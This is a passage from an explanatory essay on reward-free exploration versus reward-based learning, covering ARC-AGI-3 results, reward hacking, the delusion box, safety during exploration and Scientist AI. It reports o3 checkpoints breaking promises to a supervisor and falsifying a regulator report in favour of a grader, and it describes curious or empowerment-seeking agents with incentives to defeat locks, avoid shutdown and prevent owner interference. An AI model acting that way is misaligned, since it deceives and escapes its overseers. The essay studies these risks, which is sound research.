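A robot that has watched many kitchens would still have much less to find out in a new one than a robot that has seen none. How much exploration is acceptable depends on how many goals will follow and how harmful a wasted action is, so no general argument can settle the fourth premise. Settling it requires tests in which agents enter unfamiliar domains and are penalized for every action.

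### ARC-AGI-3, a test with hidden goals

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of this kind. It is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unlike existing games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them could finish.

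Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a hidden goal. The official prompt tells an AI model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and the game moves to the next level when the model succeeds. Completing a level is therefore a task reward, available from the first move, although the agent has to discover how to earn it. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents an agent for these games, similarly describes an environment that withholds the dynamics, the reward function and the goal but still returns rewards. ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of the first premise, because the designers knew how to win each game and could have told the player.

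It is a better test of the fourth premise. For each level, the score is essentially

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions taken by a good human player}}{\text{actions taken by the agent}}\right)^2,$$

with a cap for agents that are much more efficient than people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent. The baseline comes from people's first attempts, so it includes their exploration.

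The scoring favours agents that explore early. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on every level but one, where it takes three times as many actions, loses 5.9 points if that level is the first and 29.6 if it is the last. Extra exploration on the first level therefore loses few points, and it raises the total score if the knowledge saves enough actions later.

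Agents that explored broadly still scored low. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition tried as many different things as possible so that they might win by chance. StochasticGoose, the winner, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and scored 12.58 per cent. The runner-up kept a map of the states it had seen and scored 6.71 per cent. The leading language models scored below 1 per cent when the full benchmark appeared in March 2026.

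Models have since improved very quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model wrote the rules of each game in a compact logical form and invented a shorthand to track the state. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives newer results for three other models. The table shows the percentage scores under two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

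| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found a similar effect with an earlier model. The gap fits the third premise, since a model that retains information about how a game works can use it on later levels. But memory would also help a model pursue a single goal, so the gap is only weak support for the premise.

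### What the leading methods learn about each game

Many of the leading systems on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* write the rules of each game as a program, test it against past moves, and use it to plan. Some much weaker systems do this too. DreamTeam scored 38.1 per cent in May for $18,000, while Tycho scored 100 per cent in July for $2,986. The researchers reported these scores themselves, using the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the games with weaker scores using a second model and kept the better score for each.

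An explicit program is not always necessary. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared agents that described each game in text with agents that also had to maintain a program of it. With GPT-5.5, the text-only agents did better than those that also maintained a program. Agents that also had to simplify the program and check it against every recorded observation did best throughout, but used far more resources. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, the text-only agent finished every public level and took 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. It still had a description of the rules and could run short scripts, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can manage without knowing the dynamics.

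A more accurate model of the dynamics doesn't always lead to better play either. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared several ways of deciding when an agent should build or repair its program. With Claude Opus 4.8, automatic repair after every failed prediction made the program much more accurate, but the agent scored 83.07, compared with 88.49 when it could decide for itself when to request a program. A program can reproduce every move so far and still be wrong about how to win. Each version had only one run, so part of the difference in scores may be luck.

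In a later comparison with newer models, every version averaged at least 98.68, so scores could differ only slightly. The GPT-6.2 models still needed fewer actions with a program. GPT-6.2 Sol got a perfect score on the public games for about $31, roughly a hundredth of what Tycho's perfect score had cost less than four months earlier.

The successful agents keep exploring while they try to win. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without a learned exploration policy. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short batches of actions and record which guesses they have confirmed or ruled out. The agent in *OPINE-World* pursues plans that its model predicts will earn a reward. When such a plan fails, the agent finds an error in its model that matters for the goal. It also investigates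 things its model cannot yet represent, because no plan based on the model would lead it to them. When every action counts and a goal already exists, combining exploration with pursuit of the goal makes more sense than a separate phase without rewards.

The results also give some support to *Reward is enough*. These agents run on language models trained on text and, in many cases, with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their skill at investigating an unfamiliar game may come in large part from those earlier rewards. ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can learn new dynamics in very few actions, but not that it could have acquired this skill without rewards.

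### What would count against exploring first

Any objective can be called a reward, and a reward can be defined even for sitting still. If the term is used this loosely, no observation could contradict *Reward is enough*. Supporters of reward-free learning can make their own claim equally untestable by counting every successful agent as evidence for world models, including agents that learned their models while pursuing a task reward. The dispute is substantive only where the two sides expect different results, as they do for coverage, reuse and the total resources required.

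Exploring without a task reward should lead the agent to parts of the environment that it would otherwise miss. The fair comparison is with an agent that receives the task reward plus a novelty bonus for the same number of steps. If the second agent reaches as many places and discovers as many of the environment's mechanisms, withholding the reward did not improve coverage.

A test of reuse should take its later goals from people who had no part in designing the exploration method, so that the designers cannot choose an intrinsic reward to fit the test. The strongest baseline would be an agent trained on a wide variety of rewarded tasks. If that agent adapts to new goals in an unfamiliar domain as quickly as one that explored the domain beforehand, the third premise may still be true, but it would no longer be a reason to delay setting a reward.

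Total cost has to include the exploration. Let $C$ be the cost of exploring, $a$ the cost of adapting to each goal afterwards, and $b_i$ the cost of the $i$-th goal for an agent that learns from rewards throughout and keeps its data. Exploring first is cheaper over $N$ goals if

$$C + Na < b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_N.$$

In the Craftax results, exploring first breaks even at the second goal, but only if the other agent learns every goal from scratch. If keeping its data halved the training that agent needed for every goal after the first, the break-even point would move to the fourth. Exploring first would usually not reduce total training in a domain where people rarely set that many goals.

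Existing benchmarks test parts of this argument. Lehmann and colleagues point to WorldTest, which lets an agent learn a model without rewards and then tests its predictions and plans. A modified version of ARC-AGI-3 could test the rest. One group of agents would get 200 actions in a game with no sign of winning or losing, and would then receive five winning conditions, one after another. A second group would have the first condition from the start and keep everything it learned as it moved through the other four. If the second group needed fewer actions in total to satisfy all five, exploring first would have wasted actions in that game.

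## Whether learning without rewards makes agents safer

Agents might also be safer if they learn how the world works before they have a task reward. An agent trained on a flawed reward may learn to exploit the flaw, or to do whatever it believes will earn reward. An agent that learns first has no such incentive while it gains most of its knowledge, and people can write the reward later, when they understand the environment better.

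Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and each metre of approach earns one point. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres further away, so each lap earns 60 points and 17 laps earn 1,020. Deducting a point for every metre of retreat would make each lap worth zero.

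### Models that follow the grader

The bicycle had no representation of its reward and circled only because circling had been rewarded. A language model can represent the grader, the process that scores its answers, and choose its answers accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt shows a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

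Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because graders mostly reward what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to distinguish reward-seeking from trying to give users what they want, by changing what a model believes. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and style guides, about a world where OpenAI's code grader rewards one way of writing a program and users prefer another. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never show an AI model acting on these preferences, so neither copy has an example to imitate.

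Both preferences have to appear. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might infer that users agree with it and comply for their sake. For a feature $f$, a grader $G$ and an opposing authority $D$, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where the first term is how often the model shows the feature if it believes the grader rewards it and the other authority prefers the opposite. The second term is the rate when those beliefs are reversed.

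Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained o3 for capability without safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

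They then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The gap was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early checkpoint (40 and 24 per cent). A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

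To check the method, the researchers trained models to please one authority each. The largest gaps usually indicated the correct authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. On one style feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one model but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

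The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. One negative result can't show that o3 was unusual, but it suggests that training on rewards doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also compared less reward training with more. Testing the safety argument requires a comparison with a model that gained the same skills without rewards, which they didn't have.

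Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) suggests why reward-seeking might spread. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a model gets 100,000 practice attempts, divided equally among its environments. It can practise a trick that works in only one environment at most 10,000 times if there are 10 environments, and at most 100 times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can be useful in every environment, so the model can practise it in all 100,000 attempts either way. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same process, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it was rare at first. For this to happen,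 reward-seeking must get more reward than local tricks on average and carry over to new environments at least as well.

A reader of that work objected that arithmetic also carries over between environments and isn't reward-seeking. This is fair, since varied environments favour all general skills, including the ones people want. Still, the prediction counts against the main alternative to exploring first, training an agent on many different rewarded tasks. That agent may learn as much about the world as one that explores without rewards, but its training is also the kind most likely to teach it to follow the grader.

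### The delusion box

The clearest theoretical support for the safety argument is a thought experiment in Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In it, everything an agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to change its observations in any way.

The household robot can earn an average of 1.76 points by wiping the counter in a three-step episode. If it can program the box before the episode starts, it can receive 3 points by making the box report one point at every step. An agent that plans to maximise the reward it receives will therefore program the box and leave the counter dirty. After that, only damage to the agent or the box can lower its reward. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable circumstances, such an agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

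A knowledge-seeking agent, which values only what reduces its uncertainty about the world, gains nothing from falsifying its inputs. Let $W$ be the unknown facts about the world, $e$ an honest observation and $d(e)$ the version that comes out of the box. Processing an observation cannot add information about the world, so

$$I(W; d(e)) \le I(W; e).$$

Looking directly at the card in the sealed box gives the robot one bit of information. If the delusion box always reports heads, the robot learns nothing from looking.

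The conclusion depends on the agent's intrinsic objective. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions would program the box to show the same thing forever, since that is easy to predict. One that seeks entropy would make the box generate random symbols, if it could. The inequality protects only an agent that correctly measures information about the world, and practical curiosity rewards approximate that measure.

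Aslanides added a version of the temptation to the maze described earlier. A reward-maximising agent first searched for the dispenser that supplied its reward. When a tile that would modify the agent came within six steps, the furthest ahead it could plan, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. After that, every observation carried the maximum reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful.

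The thought experiment and the maze both concern agents that foresee the effects of tampering. An agent that learns by trial and error has no reason to approach the tile until it has stepped on it by chance, and it may learn a useful habit long before then. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act in ways that earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. The delusion box shows what a perfect reward-maximiser would do, but that may poorly describe many systems trained on rewards.

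### When the flawed reward arrives later

Every useful agent eventually gets a goal, and whoever writes it can make the same mistakes after exploration as before. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem. Suppose people replace the true reward with a stand-in, and neither gives all policies the same value. If the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, there is always some change of policy that improves its score on the stand-in but worsens the true result, unless the two rewards rank policies in the same way. The proof relies on value being occupancy multiplied by reward, and it does not depend on whether the agent is given the reward function before or after exploring.

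Good knowledge of the environment can make the mistake worse. Suppose the owner of the household robot gives it a point for every step in which the kitchen camera shows no crumbs. A robot that began with this reward might wipe the counter for months without discovering that covering the crumbs with a tea towel earns the same points. A robot that has already learned what is in every drawer and how cloth falls can find this out on its first day by planning. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect language models with a better understanding of their own situation to discover reward-seeking more readily, even without additional reward training. Much of that understanding probably comes from predicting text, before the model receives any reward.

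An agent can satisfy a goal without doing what the user intended, even when the goal isn't a numerical reward. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes a model that learns from internet video by treating a later frame as the goal of what came before. Users can then give it a picture of the result they want, including goals it never trained on. A picture specifies only what is visible in one frame, so a model given a picture of a finished wall could build the wall or stand in front of another that looks the same. The paper's results include a section on reward hacking.

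A planner can also exploit errors in its own world model. Suppose 10,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the plan that looks best will be worth almost four points less than the model predicts, because the planner has in effect searched for the largest error.

*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports a policy that exploited a flaw in its learned model. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded random play in a video game where monsters throw fireballs, trained a model on the recordings, and then trained a policy inside the model to survive as long as possible. The policy learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the least random version of the model, it survived for about 2,100 steps, but in the real game it lasted about 190, slightly less than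 a player acting at random. Making the model's predictions more random removed the flaw, and a policy trained that way survived for almost 1,100 steps in the real game.

In small environments, Jin and colleagues' guarantee limits this kind of exploitation, but a robot with a camera has no such protection.

Postponing the reward does have one clear safety benefit. The owner can ask for the plan before the robot moves, see the tea towel in it, and correct the reward without collecting new data. This works as long as the owner can follow the plan and recognize a bad one. However, any agent with a good enough world model can show its plan before acting, even if it learned from rewards.

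### Damage done while exploring

An agent that has to prepare for every goal must also visit places where nobody would want it to go. The robot cannot learn how the stairs work, or what happens when it turns on an empty cooker, without trying them or being told. In Jin and colleagues' protocol, each episode ends with a return to the start, which undoes any damage the agent has done. Few real environments allow this. If an action has a one per cent chance of destroying the robot, and the robot needs 500 tries to estimate its effects, its chance of surviving them all is below one per cent.

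In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. The agent can never stop testing actions it has neglected, because any of them might turn out to be better. Theorists often avoid this outcome by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

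The theorem is about agents that maximise reward, so the weakness it describes isn't specific to reward-free learning. But an agent with a task reward can settle for a good policy and leave the cooker alone, an option that isn't open to an agent that has to explore everything. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that learns from a mentor and lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. This agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, but it doesn't have to test dangerous actions itself.

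An agent can also stay within a safety limit while exploring without a task reward. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022), by Ruiquan Huang, Jing Yang and Yingbin Liang, assumes that the agent starts with one policy already known to be safe. The agent uses its data to identify other policies that keep the expected cost below a set limit, and explores only with those. With high probability, every policy it uses during exploration stays within the limit, and it needs about as many episodes as the best methods without a safety limit.

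The limit applies to the average cost of an episode, so an agent can stay within it and still cause a rare disaster. Someone also has to define the cost in advance, as BFM-Zero's designers did with penalties for straining joints and slipping. A cost for falling downstairs expresses what people value, even though it is not a task reward, and it can be just as incomplete as one. If the owner forgets to include harm to the cat, the robot's experiments on the cat will add nothing to its measured cost.

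### Why curiosity can favour access and control

Safety limits matter all the more because some intrinsic rewards give an agent a reason to get past them. Suppose the owner keeps the study locked, and inside are five sealed cards, each equally likely to say heads or tails. An agent that seeks information would gain five bits by getting in and reading the cards, and it has no reason to respect the lock unless the designer adds one. Knowledge-seeking agents also tend to avoid traps, and they could avoid the off switch for the same reason, since an agent that is off learns nothing.

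Empowerment creates a more direct conflict. If the robot can choose whether the study door opens, and the door always responds, it has one bit of empowerment. If the owner blocks half of its attempts, its empowerment falls to 0.32 bits, so the robot would gain 0.68 bits by preventing the owner from interfering. A master key that lets it choose among eight rooms instead of two would raise its empowerment from one bit to three.

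These incentives follow from the formulas, but the small agents tested so far have had little opportunity to act on them. An information-seeking agent's incentive fades as it becomes less uncertain, whereas control stays just as valuable to an agent that maximizes empowerment. Empowerment therefore seems the worse objective for an agent that people need to be able to interrupt.

Even without the task reward, a curious agent is still trained to raise a score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously several similar motivations that training might produce, each with its own risks.

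### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that learns about the world without being an agent. One part is a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The system is meant to have no goals of its own and to take no actions in the world. It therefore differs from a knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses its own experiences, and from LeCun's design, which uses its world model to minimise costs.

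Scientist AI keeps several theories and weights each by its probability, so that it doesn't become overconfident in one. Suppose a planned action has a one per cent chance of causing serious harm under a theory with probability 0.9, and a 60 per cent chance under a theory with probability 0.1. The overall estimate is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.069$, or about seven per cent. A rule that blocks anything above five per cent would stop the action, even though the risk is only one per cent under the more probable theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI in this way to check actions proposed by other AI agents. They also want it to help human researchers, including those working on AI safety.

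The separation may be hard to maintain. Someone could ask the system which of a list of commands is most likely to make money, run that command, report the result and ask again. The loop would then be an agent with a goal, even though the part that answers questions has none. Keeping the system safe would depend more on institutions that control who can use it, and for what, than on its design.

Used as a guardrail, the system would face the same problem as a world model used by a planner. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. An agent that submits a thousand harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent. The guardrail therefore has to withstand a deliberate search for its mistakes, which is much harder than being accurate on average. Limiting how many plans an agent can submit would help.

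Even a system that only answers questions can influence the world. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, so a system trained for accuracy could come to favour forecasts that make themselves true. Designers can reduce this risk by training the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but then its answers may be wrong once people do see them.

The proposal also leaves open where new data will come from. A system that only observes can confuse causes with coincidences, like the robot that had seen people push the door only in dry weather. Scientist AI could calculate which experiment would be most informative and let people decide whether to run it. That would keep a curious agent out of the locked study, but the system would learn only as fast as people could approve and run the experiments. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to let an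 agent run them instead.

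## Tasks for which learning from a reward works better

People often know exactly what they want before an agent starts to learn, and can write a reward that captures it. In those cases, withholding the reward from the agent has little benefit.

### Four tests for a well-specified task

Four tests make the definition of a well-specified task precise enough to choose a method:

1. The score is correct, so an agent can't score highly without doing what people want.
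2. The agent can get the score during training, often enough to learn from it.
3. The goal will not change.
4. Trials are cheap, and a bad one does no lasting harm.

If a task passes all four, a reward-aware agent can limit its learning to the parts of the environment that affect the score. Suppose a board game offers 30 legal moves at every turn. After ten turns there are $30^{10}$ lines of play, or about 590 trillion. If the agent learns from early defeats that only three moves per turn are worth considering, it has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ lines left to study. An agent preparing for any reward can't discard the others, because a later task might reward losing quickly.

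This saving depends on the reward being informative early on. In the worst case, going by the earlier episode counts, knowing the one reward in advance saves few episodes compared with preparing for a short list of rewards. Even so, an agent with only one goal has no later goals that would benefit from broader exploration.

An agent without a goal usually needs more trials than one with a goal, so expensive trials hurt it more. Failing the fourth test is therefore a weaker argument for reward-free exploration than it may seem. Expensive trials are a better argument for learning from recordings or in a simulator, with or without a reward.

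### AlphaZero

Chess suits learning from a reward because every training game ends with a score of −1, 0 or 1 under the rules, the rules stay the same, and a lost game uses up only computing time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero was trained on this score, starting from random play and using no human games.

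AlphaZero's neural network reads a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before moving, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that look promising and that it has seldom tried. The number of times it tries each move gives an improved set of probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network to reduce

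$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. If the network estimated 0.2 and AlphaZero won, the first term is 0.64, and training raises the estimate. The second term moves the network's first guess towards the result of the search, so the next search starts from a better guess.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Four hours somewhat understates the computation, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at the same time. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many.

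Even so, AlphaZero trained on at most 2.9 billion of the more than $10^{40}$ legal chess positions. It was also selective when it played, examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

MuZero later reached a strength similar to AlphaZero's without being given the rules, which suggests that unknown dynamics alone are not a good reason to train without a reward. A changing goal is a better reason. The researchers trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and they would have to train the chess network again if the goal became to lose as fast as possible, even though the pieces would move the same way.

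### Proof checkers and test suites

Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier returns 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics, the verifier can compare the final answer with a known solution. For code, it runs tests and returns 1 only if the code passes all of them.

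A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

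A formal proof has to be right at every step, unlike a final answer, which can be right by luck. In the programming language Lean, each step of a proof is a command called a tactic, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks the result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which is built on this system. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need three and five more tactics, only the longer part counts, and the return after the split is −5. This rewards AlphaProof for dividing problems evenly.

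AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. Reward training came last and took about 80,000 chip-days. For this stage, a language model translated about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm because the network could still practice proving or disproving the resulting statements, and Lean could check either kind of proof.

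In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each took two to three days, during which AlphaProof generated variants of the problem and trained on those too. On a set of university competition problems, it solved 27.9 per cent with two minutes of computing on one chip per problem, and 56.1 per cent with 500 chip-days of this extra training. Training again for a single problem is nearly the opposite of preparing for every goal, and it works because Lean can score any attempt at a new problem immediately.

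Reward training of this kind no longer requires the resources of a large company. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) released the data, code and weights for a Lean prover whose reward training took 45 hours on eight graphics processors. With up to 16 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8 per cent of MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems. AlphaProof solved over 96 per cent but used more than 10,000 times as much computing.

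### Code that passes weak tests

Programming tasks seem to pass all four tests too, but whether they pass the first depends on how good the test suite is. Suppose a developer asks for a function that recognises leap years and tests it on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A function that only checks divisibility by four would pass, although it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. The verifier returns 1 for both this function and a correct one, so the reward does not train the model to prefer the correct one.

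The mathematics of GRPO shows when training removes such errors and when it reinforces them. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a certain feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the scores of the attempts that contain the feature gives a total proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If four of ten attempts succeed, a faulty step that appears in one success and four failures gets $1/4 - 4/6 = -0.42$, so the model learns to avoid it. If three of the successes use the divisible-by-four shortcut and no failures do, the shortcut gets 0.75, while the correct function appears in only one success and gets 0.25.

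An outcome reward can discourage bad reasoning, but only if bad reasoning usually leads to failure, and with weak tests it often leads to success. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a favourable case, in which a model simplified strings of letters using fixed rules. The reward depended only on the last letter and the format, so attempts with invalid steps could still earn it. Training with GRPO nevertheless kept invalid steps rare. A second method, which imitated successful attempts, produced many more invalid steps because it copied whatever mistakes those attempts contained.

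A flawed score becomes more dangerous as a model runs more trials. If the model finds a loophole once in 10,000 attempts, it will find it about 100 times in a million, and each success makes the next more likely. Even proof checking needs care. Kripner and Straka found that the software connecting their prover to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported every proof and checked it separately.

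Withholding a flawed test suite until after exploration would only postpone the reward hacking. The developer needs better tests, and random ones may not be enough. The leap-year shortcut is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so testing 100 random years would expose it only about half the time, and testing 500 would expose it about 98 per cent of the time. Deliberately testing century years needs fewer tests, but the developer has to think of including them.

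### Prediction first, rewards later

Language models are the most successful combination of the two approaches. They first learn to predict text without any task reward, and are later trained with verifiable rewards. The first stage is not strictly reward-free, because people wrote the text for their own purposes and it reflects what they value as well as how things work. But the models get most of their knowledge from prediction, as LeCun's cake analogy suggests.

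Prediction training and reinforcement learning both contribute. *PRISM* (2026) reports that an additional round of prediction training on selected data raised the average score on six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and that reinforcement learning then added 8 to 12. Without the additional round, reinforcement learning left most models near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports that combining prediction with task reward beat imitating an expert by 5.4 points on ALFWorld.

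Researchers disagree about whether the second stage teaches a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use methods it already has more often. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Reward training raises its success rate on the first to 90 per cent but lowers its success rate on the second to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only the first.

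Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, reward-trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they started from did better with many. On one mathematics benchmark, the original model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after reward training, and found that the original model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each.

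*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Under a measure that also required correct reasoning, reward training helped at every number of attempts. But lucky answers probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found the pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder if the tests are good.

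The letter-rewriting experiment is the best evidence that reward training can create something new, because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew everything their model had seen. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", for example, simplifying "bae" to "a" takes two steps. The hardest problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it had to combine steps into shortcuts. Before reward training, it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, mostly with valid shortcuts it had not seen in training. A larger language model learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits.

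In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that both sides can be right, because the result depends on what the model can already do. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations.

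Models that had practised each operation perfectly, but never mixed them, solved no test problems in 64 attempts. Reward training didn't help two of the three models. The third improved, and according to its logs it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. After only 100 examples of mixed sequences, one of the models that had not improved could solve 6 per cent of the test problems on a single attempt, and reward training raised this to 45 per cent. Its success within 64 attempts also rose, from 18 to 48 per cent, so reward training did more than improve what the model could already do reliably.

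These were small models on an artificial task, but the explanation follows from the GRPO formula: the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by adding worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of the model's ability before each round of reward training. This raised success within 256 attempts by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. Some of the new ability therefore came from the teacher that wrote the solutions.

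*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that reward training helped partly competent models most. Timing may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reward training improved success within 32 attempts when researchers applied it directly to a model still learning to predict text.

Reward training is also useful when it only makes an agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. A user who needs one good answer benefits greatly if the success rate rises from 2 to 90 per cent, even if 128 attempts and a verifier could have found the same answer. More important for the choice between learning with and without rewards, an agent learns poorly from a reward until it sometimes succeeds, and learning from prediction is one way to get it to that point.

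### Relearning the dynamics after the reward

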